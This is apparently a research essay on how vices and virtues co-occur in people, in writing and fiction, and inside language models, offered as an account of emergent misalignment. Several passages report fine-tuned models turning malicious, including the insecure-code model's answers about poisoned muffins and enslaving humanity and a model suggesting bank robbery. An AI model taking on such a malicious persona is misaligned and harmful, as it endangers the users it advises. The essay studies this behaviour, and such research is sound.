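In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that the correlation between behavior in one situation and behavior in another, or a personality test score, is rarely much above 0.30. Some philosophers went further. Gilbert Harman questioned whether character traits exist at all. John Doris denied that most people have broad traits such as honesty or compassion, but allowed for very local ones, such as bravery at sea among friends.

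According to *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge*, this case rests largely on four studies. One is Hartshorne and May's. In another, Stanley Milgram persuaded ordinary people to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. In the third, Alice Isen and Paula Levin found that people who had just come across a coin were far more helpful. In the fourth, John Darley and Daniel Batson found that theology students in a hurry often walked past a man who seemed to need help.

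Only Hartshorne and May observed the same people in many different situations. The other three studies show that circumstances strongly affect how the average person behaves, but they observed each person in only one situation, so they cannot show whether the people who behave best in one situation also behave best in another. For example, everyone might help less when in a hurry, while the kindest people remain the most helpful.

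Situations predict a single act only about as well as traits do, which makes the limit of 0.30 for traits seem less damning. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted several famous results of social psychology into correlations, including Milgram's and Darley and Batson's, and got values of about 0.40.

*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides were right, situationists about behavior at a given moment and trait theorists about people's typical behavior over long periods. This settles most of the psychological dispute but does less to answer Doris, since someone who is honest only on average is not honest in the sense that moral philosophers usually mean. But the explanation from human text requires only that a person who behaves badly in one way be more likely to behave badly in others, even if virtue and vice are not reliable. Correlations well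 below 0.30 are enough for that.

### Single acts and questionnaire scales

The size of those correlations still matters for how strongly a model's vices should be linked. They are usually smaller between acts than between questionnaires:

| What researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Copying from an answer key on two tests | about 0.70 |
| Copying and adding answers to a timed test | about 0.29 |
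| Cheating inside and outside the classroom | about 0.17 |
| Honesty-Humility and one chance to cheat, in the studies that Heck and colleagues pooled | about 0.33 |
| Self-reported likelihood of crime and cheating at dice, in *What Deters Crime?* | 0.08 |
| Questionnaires on the three dark triad traits | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Questionnaires on D and aggression | about 0.66 |

The first row is an exception because the two acts are almost identical. The comparison also puts behavior at some disadvantage, since a questionnaire asks what someone is generally like. Diener and Larsen make this point about ratings by observers, which average over many occasions. In one study they cite, raters judged how angry and defiant delinquents were, and these judgments correlated at 0.52 across situations. Another study, which recorded single instances of punctuality, found little consistency.

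Averaging alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the table. Suppose that lying and cruelty, as long-run tendencies, correlate at 0.5 across people, and that any two lies correlate at 0.2, as do any two cruel acts. Then one lie and one cruel act will correlate at only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. So weak correlations between acts do not prove that questionnaires exaggerate how closely vices are connected. Halo effects and faulty memory may also contribute to the gap. To measure how much, researchers would need to observe many acts of several vices in the same people.

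The difference matters for a language model even if averaging explains all of it. Suppose a model had learned about people only from records of their acts, with the correlations in this example. One lie by a character would raise the model's estimate of that character's next cruel act by only 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of lying. Thousands of consistent lies, as in a fine-tuning dataset, would reveal the character's long-run tendency to lie much more clearly, but would raise the figure for any one cruel act to only about 0.22. A model trained on statements about what people are generally like could learn the full 0.5 correlation between the traits, and might infer from a single lie that the character is a liar. Its vice clusters should therefore be tighter than those of a model that had learned only from behavior.

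## How traits go together in descriptions, language and fiction

A language model learns about people only from writing, so the vices it associates with each other should depend on how writers describe people. Those descriptions reflect what people do, but also what writers believe about people and what their words mean. They may exaggerate how closely vices go together, but they also tend to distinguish incompetence from wickedness, which affects what a model should infer from careless code.

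### Beliefs about which traits go together

Someone who hears that a new neighbor is cruel will probably expect the neighbor to be selfish too, without having seen any selfish behavior. Such expectations are part of an implicit personality theory, which is called implicit because people use it without stating it.

The beliefs are fairly selective. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people one of two lists of a person's traits, which were identical except that one included "warm" and the other "cold". Those who read "warm" were much more likely than those who read "cold" to think the person was generous and good-natured, but the two groups were about equally likely to think the person was honest and reliable.

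In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg, Carnot Nelson and P. S. Vivekananthan mapped people's beliefs about which traits go together. They asked students to sort trait words into groups that each described one person, then used multidimensional scaling to place words that were often grouped together close to each other on a map. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* explains that they found two stable axes, one from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Words like "warm" and "helpful" are near one end of the social axis, and "cold" and "irritable" are near the other. The intellectual axis runs from words like "persistent" and "scientific" to words like "foolish". Psychologists now usually call the two dimensions warmth and competence.

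### Likeness and likelihood

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that beliefs about traits come more from language than from experience. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, people trying to remember how someone behaved fill the gaps with behaviors that have similar meanings. In 1977 Shweder wrote that the average person "confuses propositions about likeness with propositions about co-occurrence likelihood".

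To test this, they compared three tables, each with one number for every pair of behaviors. For the first, observers counted behaviors as they happened, and researchers correlated the counts across the people observed. For the second, the same observers later rated the same people from memory. The third contained judgments of how similar the names of the behaviors are in meaning. The second table should resemble the first if memory is accurate, and the third if the hypothesis is right.

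In data that Theodore Newcomb published in 1931 on 30 boys at a summer camp, behaviors correlated much more strongly in observers' ratings than in daily records. In the records, boys who loudly expressed delight or disapproval were hardly more likely than others to talk a lot at the table (a correlation of 0.08). When the observers later rated the boys, the correlation between these two behaviors was 0.92. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, reprint the figures for five such behaviors, all related to extraversion. The ten correlations among them average 0.16 in the records and 0.76 in the ratings.

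Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies of this kind in 1979. On average, the pattern of correlations in memory-based ratings correlated 0.75 with similarity of meaning but only about 0.25 with the recorded behavior. They denied that differences between people are organized into the broad traits that observers think they see, though they did not deny that people differ in stable ways.

### What the critics found

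Jack Block and two colleagues replied in 1979 that counting behaviors is too crude to measure complex psychological concepts. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed but called the objection irrelevant, because they needed a simple record of behavior to compare with memory, not a personality test.

Romer and Revelle found that records of behavior can hide correlations because observers usually assign each act to a single category. If observers record a remark as advice, they don't also record it as a suggestion, even though it is both, so the counts for advising and suggesting can look unrelated even if the same people do a lot of both. In Shweder and D'Andrade's earlier study of a videotaped family, the correlation between advising and suggesting was 0 in the immediate record and 0.51 in the ratings from memory. Their observers were free to use several categories for one act, but Romer and Revelle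 suspected that they seldom did.

To test their explanation, Romer and Revelle had eight graduate students read 32 sentences about eight imaginary men, such as one describing Rick as self-confident at a meeting. Four students chose which of eight traits best described each sentence. The other four rated every sentence on all eight traits. All the students then rated the men from memory.

| Tables compared | Average of the seven studies | One trait chosen per sentence | All traits rated |
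|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and meaning | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate record and meaning | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Immediate record and memory | about 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The results resembled Shweder and D'Andrade's when students chose one trait per sentence. But when students rated all the traits, the immediate record followed similarity of meaning as closely as memory did, so the supposed distortion disappeared.

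The experiment shows that the coding method can produce the pattern, but it is weak evidence about real behavior because it had only eight participants and its sentences already described the men in trait words. A later experiment used videotaped group discussions instead of sentences. When judges rated how well each act fitted each of the 16 categories, the correlations in their immediate records were much closer to those in other judges' later estimates. The true correlations between behaviors are therefore probably higher than those in the old records, but they may not be as high as the ones people remember.

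### Adjectives and verbs

How closely a description follows word meanings also depends on which words it uses. Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, describe someone who puts a pack of caviar in a bag, jokes with the cashier and walks out of the supermarket. Verbs like "take" and "joke" describe what happened, while "dishonest" is an interpretation that an observer would withdraw on learning that the person owned the shop.

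In one study, 225 students in Mannheim imagined a person in one of several settings, such as a pub or a demonstration. They judged how often the person would do ten things, described by verbs such as "tease" and "criticize", and how well six adjectives would apply. Another 30 students judged how similar the words were in meaning. The correlations among the first group's judgments had an average correlation of 0.83 with similarity of meaning for adjectives, but only 0.24 for verbs. The study used few words and imaginary people, but the difference is very large.

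How vices cluster in a model may depend on the kind of text it learned from. Gossip, obituaries and reviews are full of adjectives, and "cruel" and "callous" will go together in them whatever the people described actually did. Court transcripts and computer logs mostly record acts, so they should show weaker clusters. Insecure code also records acts, so a model trained on it can use the relationships among words like "malicious" and "deceitful" only if it first interprets the code in those terms.

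### Correlations predicted from wording

Researchers can use language models to study how traits go together without asking anyone to rate a person. The lexical hypothesis in psychology holds that languages tend to have single words for the most important personality characteristics. Psychologists usually apply it by asking many people to rate themselves or others on a long list of adjectives. In 2023 Andrew Cutler and David Condon instead put adjectives in short sentences about a person and compared how a language model represented them, an approach they called the deep lexical hypothesis. The three largest factors closely resembled those from surveys, though neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly.

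Other researchers have used the wording of questionnaire items to predict how people's answers will correlate. In 2014 Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues did this for surveys about leadership and motivation at work, using software that measures how similar items are in meaning. The software predicted most of the pattern in real answers to these surveys, but it did much worse on a personality test. More recently, Björn Hommel and Ruben Arslan trained a language model on items and the correlations between real answers to them. The model could then predict correlations for new items, including personality items, and did better for whole scales than for single items.

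Romer and Revelle suggest that these results may show that people use words correctly. If they do, their ratings should follow the meanings of the words, just as measurements of rectangles should show that length and width are separate quantities. Skeptics could instead take the results to mean that questionnaires mostly measure language. Meaning is also hard to measure without measuring beliefs about people. Semin and Greenslade cite a 1981 study by Michael Gara and Seymour Rosenberg, who found that judgments of similar meaning partly reflect how often people think two traits occur together.

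These studies support the claim that text reflects which traits tend to occur together, since a model can recover much of the pattern from text alone, though near-synonyms probably account for some of that success. "Cruel" and "callous" are close in meaning, so it is not surprising if training a model to be cruel also makes it callous. But the explanation from human text has to account for links between vices as different as hiding a security hole and recommending poison, which similarity of meaning gives less reason to expect.

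### The dimensions of fictional characters

Fiction contains far more villainy than most people meet in life, and there are unusually good data on how readers and viewers see its characters. On the Open Psychometrics website, volunteers rate characters on scales from 1 to 100, such as where Hermione Granger falls between cowardly and brave. The 2023 release contains 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters by 3.4 million people. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* reports that when the raters were repeatedly split into two random halves, the relations among traits in one half matched those in the other almost perfectly, at 0.998. Averaging so many raters removes any halo effect particular to one person but keeps the impressions the audience shares, including those the writers wanted to create.

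Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypometrics, a Pragmateia*, analyzed ratings of 2,000 characters from 341 stories on 464 traits. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the dimension that accounts for the most variation, then the one at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. They named each dimension after the character types at its ends. Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Archetypes and gender in fiction*, report how much each one explains:

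| Dimension | Traits at the first end | Traits at the second end | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool–Hero | weak, incompetent, lazy, stupid | powerful, capable, purposeful, intelligent | 24.4% |
| Angel–Demon | safe, pure, virtuous, humble | dangerous, depraved, corrupt, arrogant | 20.4% |
| Traditionalist–Adventurer | serious, predictable, humorless, uncreative | playful, unpredictable, funny, creative | 14.6% |
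| Lone Wolf–Diva | rugged, stoic, independent, blunt | refined, dramatic, dependent, sensitive | 6.2% |
| Outcast–Sophisticate | unlucky, unsophisticated, traumatized | fortunate, sophisticated, confident | 5.1% |
| Brute–Geek | physical, mainstream, simple-minded | intellectual, weird, complex | 3.8% |

Zhang, Prama and colleagues (2026) report in *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* that the six dimensions account for 74.6% of the variance. Depravity, corruption and arrogance cluster at the Demon end of the second dimension and appear in the same characters, while incompetence and laziness belong to a different dimension.

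The sizes of the Fool–Hero and Angel–Demon dimensions are more informative than their separation, because singular value decomposition always produces dimensions at right angles. If characters mostly varied from good in every way to bad in every way, one dimension would be much larger than the other. If competence and goodness varied by the same amount and correlated at ρ, the method would find one dimension that combines them, with variance proportional to 1 + ρ, and another that contrasts them, with variance proportional to 1 − ρ. With a ρ of 0.5, the first would be three times as large as the second. The actual shares, 24.4% and 20.4%, imply a ρ of only about 0.09.

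This is quite different from ratings of social groups, in which a single good–bad judgment dominated. Two likely reasons are that audiences know fictional characters well and that a story usually needs a villain capable enough to threaten the hero.

The three largest dimensions may also extend beyond fiction. *Ousiometrics* (2021), which studies the basic dimensions of meaning in language, finds that they line up with power, danger and structure, without any rotation to improve the match. Readers might therefore judge characters on these dimensions partly because the words they use vary along them.

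The mix of traits also depends on the genre. Zhang and colleagues found that the six main characters of the sitcom *Friends* occupy distinct positions overall but hardly differ on the Angel–Demon dimension, because all of them are sympathetic. A model trained only on sitcoms would see many characters who make foolish mistakes and very few who are wicked.

### Adjectives in Austen and Dickens

Ratings show what audiences think of characters, which may differ from how the text describes them. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2020), in *Tracing Personality Structure in Narratives*, worked directly from the text of six novels by Jane Austen and 15 by Charles Dickens. Their program found the adjectives in each sentence and linked them to characters, using the most recently named character when a sentence contained only a pronoun. This gave them 250 characters from Austen and 1,021 from Dickens. They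 kept the adjectives that appear in psychologists' lists of trait words, correlated their frequencies across characters, and looked for factors, as if each character had filled in a questionnaire.

The factors did not closely match the Big Five. Austen's descriptions were mainly about social and emotional qualities, and she made finer distinctions with a smaller vocabulary. Dickens used many more words, but they varied along narrower dimensions of power and dominance. Austen's and Dickens's factors were only moderately similar. A model that learned trait covariation from novels would therefore have to combine many implicit personality theories, and it might use different ones when imitating different authors.

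The method makes mistakes that could hide a vice cluster. Near the start of *Great Expectations*, the program linked the words "coarse" and "great" to the convict Abel Magwitch, but Dickens used them to describe Magwitch's clothes and leg iron. Counting adjectives also has the problem that Romer and Revelle found in behavioral records. A novelist who has called a man cruel has little reason to call him unkind in the same sentence, so two words that fit the same characters may seldom appear together. Novelists also often reveal vice through action, which a count of adjectives misses. Major characters, however, attract more adjectives of every kind, which can make unrelated traits seem to go together. Fischer and colleagues compared their results with randomized data, including a version that preserved how often each character appeared, to help judge how far their factors could be due to chance.

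### How much writing could exaggerate

If people write about one another as they remember one another, text should make vices look more closely connected than they are. Newcomb's data give a rough idea of how large this effect could be, although they concern extraversion. Suppose lying and cruelty correlate at 0.16 in behavior and at 0.76 in written descriptions. Among people who lie 2 standard deviations more than average, about 4% would then be more than 2 standard deviations above average in cruelty. Among people described as that dishonest, about 23% would be described as that cruel. The share in the whole population is 2.3% in both cases.

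The real exaggeration is probably smaller, because the records behind the 0.16 figure understate how strongly behaviors go together, and not all writing consists of judgments from memory. Even so, a model that learned from descriptions could link vices more tightly than they are linked in people's long-run conduct.

### What careless code should imply

In the forum exchange about the persona selection model, a commenter argued that insecure code usually comes from decent people who don't know any better. On the character dimensions, the commenter thought such code should make a model more of a Fool but no more of a Demon.

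Even if incompetence and malice are separate dimensions, bad code is evidence of both, because either can produce it. Suppose that incompetence and malice are uncorrelated, and that the insecurity of someone's code equals 0.9 times their incompetence plus 0.44 times their malice, all measured in standard deviations from the average. If the code is 2 standard deviations less secure than average, the best estimate is 1.8 for incompetence and about 0.9 for malice. If a comment in the code then reveals that the programmer's incompetence is 2, that explains most of the insecurity, and the estimate for malice falls to about 0.45. If bad code, incompetence and malice were instead three signs of a single good–bad factor, the same comment would raise the estimate for malice.

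The commenter also relied on competent saboteurs being rare, which is surely true among real programmers but much less true among fictional characters. In the ratings, being a Demon is a poor predictor of a character's competence, so fiction has plenty of capable villains. A model that draws on fiction could therefore assign a far higher probability to deliberate sabotage than someone who knows the software industry would.

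The insecure-code model's most striking answers, about poisoned muffins and enslaving humanity, were those of a Demon. If the model separates incompetence from malice as much as readers of fiction do, it must have treated the security holes in its training data as deliberate. The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI model that was trained on wrong advice about cars and then suggested robbing a bank. If it had treated the wrong advice as honest mistakes, it should have given worse advice about cars, and perhaps about other subjects, but it should not have suggested a crime. Alternatively, the models may connect incompetence and malice more closely than readers do.

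## The trait structure found inside language models and in their answers

Researchers have looked for human-like trait patterns in models' internal activations and in their answers to personality questionnaires. The activations of at least one model fairly closely match people's impressions of which traits go together. Questionnaire answers look much less human, and differences between models mostly reflect a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of the question. Both findings can be true because a model can hold information about how traits go together in people without having a stable personality of its own.

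### Making a direction for each trait

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Yilin Geng and three colleagues studied Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They took the traits from the website where volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as joyful–miserable.

To find the direction for a trait, the researchers first had another model write ten situations in which people at opposite ends of the scale would act differently. The situations could not name the trait or make one response the obvious choice. Qwen then responded to each situation as each of the five characters rated highest on the trait and the five rated lowest. In one prompt, for example, the character was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, described as known for being cunning. Qwen gave three responses per character and situation, for a total of 150 at each end of the scale.

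A third model scored how clearly each response expressed the trait, and the researchers discarded the unclear ones. Four people checked a sample of the remaining responses and judged that 79% expressed the intended end of the scale and 6% the opposite end. The researchers then averaged the activations at one layer, a list of 3,584 numbers, over the responses for each end of the scale and subtracted one average from the other. This produced usable directions for 385 traits.

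### Comparing the directions with human ratings

Two traits are close in the human data if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and close in the model if their directions are similar. Geng and colleagues measured both kinds of closeness as correlations for all 73,920 pairs of the 385 traits. The correlation between the two sets, called a Mantel correlation, was 0.77. It fell to about 0 when the researchers shuffled the model's trait labels.

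Near-synonyms could account for some of this match, so the researchers grouped traits that correlated at 0.8 or more, positively or negatively, in the human ratings and dropped every pair within a group. The Mantel correlation fell only to 0.71. The match was closest for traits with obvious effects on behavior, such as empath–psychopath, and almost absent for scales like Coke–Pepsi, which mean little for most characters.

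The use of named characters is a more serious problem. Suppose the same schemer is an example of both "cunning" and "selfish". The two directions will then resemble each other partly because both contain that character, and the human ratings will agree because they determined which characters the researchers used. To test this, Geng and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on the 220 traits for which all three worked:

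| What the prompt gave the model | Mantel correlation |
|---|---|
| The trait only | 0.64 |
| The character only | 0.71 |
| The character and the trait | 0.78 |

Most of the match therefore remains without any names, but this control is weakest for vices. Of 54 scales with a morally bad end, 18 did not yield enough usable responses at that end when the prompt named only the trait, apparently because safety training made the model less likely to act badly. All 18 did when the prompt gave both the character and the trait. The 220 traits exclude these 18 scales, which are among the most relevant to emergent misalignment.

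The directions also apply to text that was not used to make them. Geng and colleagues fed the model quotations from 256 other characters and measured how far the activations lay along each direction. The resulting profiles correlated with the characters' human ratings at a median of 0.33 across all 385 traits, and almost 95% of the correlations were positive. The quotations contained hardly any trait words, so the correlations did not come just from those words. Most of the errors involved characters who talk differently from how they act. For example, Little John's blunt lines made him seem cold, though audiences see him as a warm companion.

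All of these results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters. The study compared only the arrangement of the directions and did not test whether the model uses that arrangement when it answers a user.

### Competence and warmth inside the model

Two dimensions account for 59% of the variation among Qwen's trait directions. The larger accounts for 37% and runs from knowledgeable, precise and diligent to ignorant, vague and lazy. The other accounts for 22% and runs from warm, kind and forgiving to cold, cruel and vengeful. They closely resemble the competence and warmth dimensions that Rosenberg and colleagues found in students' beliefs about traits.

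Laziness and ignorance are prominent on one of Qwen's two dimensions, and cruelty and vengefulness on the other. This gives little sign that Qwen connects incompetence with malice more closely than readers of fiction do, which was one possible explanation for why a model trained on careless-looking code might turn malicious. If fine-tuning moved Qwen only toward incompetence, it should become sloppy without becoming much crueler.

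It is less clear where dishonesty fits. The scale from factual to exaggerating is among the strongest on the competence dimension, alongside ignorance and laziness, so training a model to state falsehoods might make it vaguer and lazier more than crueler. But exaggeration is a mild form of dishonesty, and a trait can have a sizable component on a dimension without being among the strongest there. The match with people does not depend on competence alone, since the Mantel correlation was still 0.61 after the researchers removed that dimension, the larger one, from every direction.

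### What pretraining contributes

Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct is a post-trained model, so its trait structure could have come from post-training instead of pretraining. Two other studies compare post-trained models with base models, which have only been pretrained.

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, looked for personality factors in next-token probabilities. They gave models 208 personal stories and asked for one adjective to describe each author. They recorded the probability the models assigned to each of 100 trait adjectives, then looked for the dimensions along which these probabilities varied most from story to story. In one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variation, and the researchers matched them to the Big Five.

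This result is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4 wrote the stories. The prompts assigned each author a high or low level of every Big Five trait, in all 32 combinations, so the Big Five were partly built into the data. Using every combination also made the traits roughly independent, so the stories cannot show which traits a model associates with each other. Some of the matches between the dimensions and the Big Five are also loose. The dimension that Suh and colleagues identify with openness runs from "anxious", "withdrawn" and "cold" to "daring", "energetic" and "creative", so it looks at least as much like a general factor of personality as like openness.

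The study is more useful for comparing base and post-trained models. The researchers used the five dimensions to predict whether each author was high or low on each trait. In three of four pairs of Llama models, these predictions were more accurate with the base version than with the post-trained one (79% against 71% for Llama 3.1 70B). Pretraining is evidently enough for a model to connect people's behavior with trait words.

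In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used questionnaire answers from 272 Taiwanese students on 16 measures, including empathy, loneliness and the Big Five. They gave 14 versions of the Qwen and Llama models a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked them to fill in the others as that student. They also built a direction for each measure from prompts describing people with the highest or lowest possible answers on it, and compared these directions with the correlations between the measures among the students.

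| Model | Match between directions and students' correlations | Strength of correlations in the model's answers, relative to the students' |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, post-trained | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 0.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama 8B, post-trained | 0.37 | 1.35 |
| Llama 8B, base | −0.06 | 1.00 |

In the base models, the directions bore almost no relation to the human pattern, but the answers still reproduced it. A simple readout could also predict students' answers from the base models' activations. So pretraining seems to supply the information, while post-training may arrange it into directions that overlap as human traits do. Alternatively, the method may work poorly on base models, which have not learned to follow instructions and so may not take on a described personality when they answer open-ended questions. Scores also depend heavily on the test. The model that Geng and colleagues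 used scored 0.77 in their study but 0.42 in this one.

If post-training does create the overlap, human text would still be the source of the pattern, but fine-tuning a base model on one vice might increase other vices less than fine-tuning a chatbot would.

The right-hand column of the table also shows that traits are more strongly correlated in larger models than among the students. In the post-trained Qwen 14B, the correlations were roughly one and a half times as strong. Correcting the students' correlations for random error removed only part of the gap. One would expect this of a model that had learned from descriptions, in which the halo effect and word meanings make traits look more closely connected than they are. Hsu and colleagues did not test that explanation, and few of their measures concern vices.

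### Questionnaires given to models

Other researchers have given models human personality tests. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. To measure this, the researchers reversed the scores of the introversion-type items and subtracted their average from the average of the other items. With answers on a scale from 1 to 5, the typical difference was close to 0 among about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

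In June 2026, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, showed how much this matters for comparing models. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Each answer in their equation depends on a trait θ and a response bias *b*, which is a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item says. On a scale with midpoint *m*, the average answers are

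forward items: θ + *b*

reversed items: 2*m* − θ + *b*

On a neuroticism scale from 1 to 5, someone with a trait level of 4 and no bias toward agreeing will average 4 on forward items like "I worry about things" and 2 on reversed items like "I keep my cool". A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 will average 4 on both. The forward and reversed averages will therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

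For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, where ρ is this correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the Big Five, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

The bias does not seem to come from chatbots' tendency to please users, since some models lean toward disagreeing. It was smaller in proprietary models than in open ones, but even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus showed more of it than the average person. Meyer and colleagues also examined 29 scales and tasks that measure personality and attitudes to risk. Models' answers looked less consistent on measures with a larger share of reversed items, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people.

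These figures describe differences between models, and 56 models with similar post-training could differ little in their traits because they share the same personality. However, the estimated trait levels cluster near the midpoint of the scale, which is evidence against a strong shared profile. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, since many of the items, such as one about liking parties, make little sense for a chatbot.

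### How agreeing with everything distorts a general factor

Response bias can create a general factor where there is none. Suppose two scales contain only forward items and a respondent has the same bias on both. The scores are then θ₁ + *b* and θ₂ + *b*. If the traits correlate at *r*, and bias accounts for a share π of the variation, the scores correlate at *r*(1 − π) + π, ignoring random error. The table uses a share of 12% for people and 85% for models, which are typical of the figures that Meyer and colleagues report:

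| Scales | True correlation | Correlation of scores among people | Correlation of scores among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated virtues, no reversed items | 0 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| A virtue and an opposing vice, no reversed items | −0.6 | −0.41 | 0.76 |
| Two related virtues, half the items reversed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the top row, the models seem to have a strong general factor of virtue, even though the two virtues are unrelated. In the middle row, kindness and cruelty are really opposed, but bias causes models that score higher on kindness to score higher on cruelty too.

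Reversing half the items fixes the total scores but can hide a real factor when researchers analyze the items separately. Suppose a trait accounts for 10% of the variation in each answer, bias for 50% and random error for the rest. Two items keyed in the same direction will correlate at 0.60. Once the researcher rescores the reversed items, a forward item and a reversed one will correlate at 0.10 − 0.50, or −0.40. A factor analysis will mostly separate forward items from reversed ones, and the trait will be hard to see.

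Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave a HEXACO questionnaire about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The main factor in both models' answers consisted almost entirely of reversed items.

The models also answered a questionnaire on dark traits. Among 365 people, Honesty-Humility correlated negatively with the dark traits, at between −0.33 and −0.57. In GPT-3.5's answers, it correlated positively with each of them, at about +0.41. A tendency to agree with every item does not obviously explain this, because the honesty scale has both forward and reversed items. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as in people, but mostly weaker. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to every question about sadism in all 401 runs, so there was no variation to correlate. None of the models' answers about dark traits were suitable for factor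 analysis.

These correlations may not mean much, because they come from repeated runs of one model. Correlations between people's scores reflect lasting differences between people. Runs of GPT-3.5 differ only through random sampling, and there is no reason why that variation should follow the same pattern.

A preference for desirable answers can also produce a general factor in language models, as it can in people, even when some items are reversed. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes "factorial collapse", in which models rate every desirable item near the maximum and the separate traits merge into one.

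High reliability does not rule out any of these problems. Sühr and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers had an internal consistency of 0.90 or more, higher than people's, but did not fit the five-factor model. Researchers who fine-tune a model on bad behavior and then report higher dark triad scores therefore need to show that the model has not just become more willing to agree with questionnaire items.

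### Models playing many people

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave personality tests to 18 models and found that some models' answers were reliable and valid, especially those of larger models with post-training. Scores on two Big Five questionnaires agreed with each other and were related as expected to other measures, such as aggression. Prompts that assigned a personality also changed how models wrote social media posts.

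Serapio-García and colleagues, however, asked the models to answer as characters, each introduced by a short self-description. One character, for example, works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. The differences they analyzed were largely differences between these characters, so valid scores show that a model can keep a character consistent from one questionnaire to another.

Even when models answer as a described person, they connect traits too closely. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer as 150 people, each described in four or five sentences. The Big Five traits correlated with one another much more strongly in these answers than among 123,828 real people, and the researchers could not fully recover the five-factor structure. When the descriptions gave mostly demographic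 facts about real people, the answers were worse on most measures.

Strong correlations among all five traits look like a general factor. A halo effect could produce them if a few cheerful sentences about hobbies give a good overall impression. Response bias or a preference for desirable answers could also produce them, and Petrov and colleagues did not separate these causes. The pattern resembles the exaggeration that Hsu and colleagues found when models answered as Taiwanese students.

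### A map of traits and a profile of one's own

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because they address different questions. Geng and colleagues asked which traits go together when the model plays various characters, and found a map of traits on which cruelty is close to coldness and far from kindness. Meyer and colleagues asked where each model's answers fall when it has no character to play. A model would have a profile if its positions on the map stayed the same however it was asked.

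A language model could know very well which traits go together in people without having a trait profile of its own, just as a casting director can know which traits make a convincing villain without being cruel. Pretraining gives the model good reason to learn how traits go together, but much less reason to develop its own profile, since the text has millions of authors. Post-training does push it toward a particular character, but perhaps mainly in conversations with users and less in its answers to personality questions, such as whether it likes parties.

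The explanation from human text could hold even if a model has no personality profile before fine-tuning. Training on thousands of examples of insecure code could give the model a profile it previously lacked, and the trait correlations it learned from human text would determine which other traits come with it. Evidence that models have no stable personality therefore doesn't weaken the explanation, though it is a reason to doubt that a model's questionnaire answers show which vices cluster together in it.

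### From the map to behavior

The third of the explanation's four claims, that models learn the pattern of traits from text, now has good support. Qwen's directions match human impressions even without synonyms or character names, and base models can use trait information before any post-training. The main doubt is about how base models store this information.

A map alone cannot establish the fourth claim, that the learned pattern causes other vices to increase when one does. Steering provides some evidence, because researchers can change one trait and check whether others change too.

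*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that the activation directions for some Big Five traits overlap, including those for agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the directions to be at right angles made steering much less effective. The overlapping part therefore seems to affect behavior, which it would have to do for one vice to lead to others.

The side effects of steering only partly follow the human pattern. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering a Big Five trait mainly changed that trait but also shifted others. Only 46% of the cases tested fitted Stability and Plasticity, the two groups that the Big Five form in people, and no model fitted them completely. The link between agreeableness and conscientiousness appeared in ten models, but the one between conscientiousness and neuroticism appeared in only one. The rarity of the second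 link is a problem for the idea that models have a general factor of personality, since those two traits had the largest loadings on it in the Chinese questionnaire data.

Hsu and colleagues compared the side effects of steering with correlations among their students. The two were related in one run on Llama 8B (a correlation of 0.28), but another run with a different kind of direction gave 0.14, which could easily be chance. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that trait directions were good for detecting personality but unreliable for controlling it, and that explicitly describing a personality in the prompt consistently overrode them.

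Steering is also an imperfect guide to the effects of training. A researcher who steers a model chooses a direction and adds all of it, including any part it shares with other traits. Gradient descent might rely more on the part specific to the trained vice, so researchers have to fine-tune a model on one vice and measure the others to see whether they change too.

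## Fine-tuning experiments on vices and virtues

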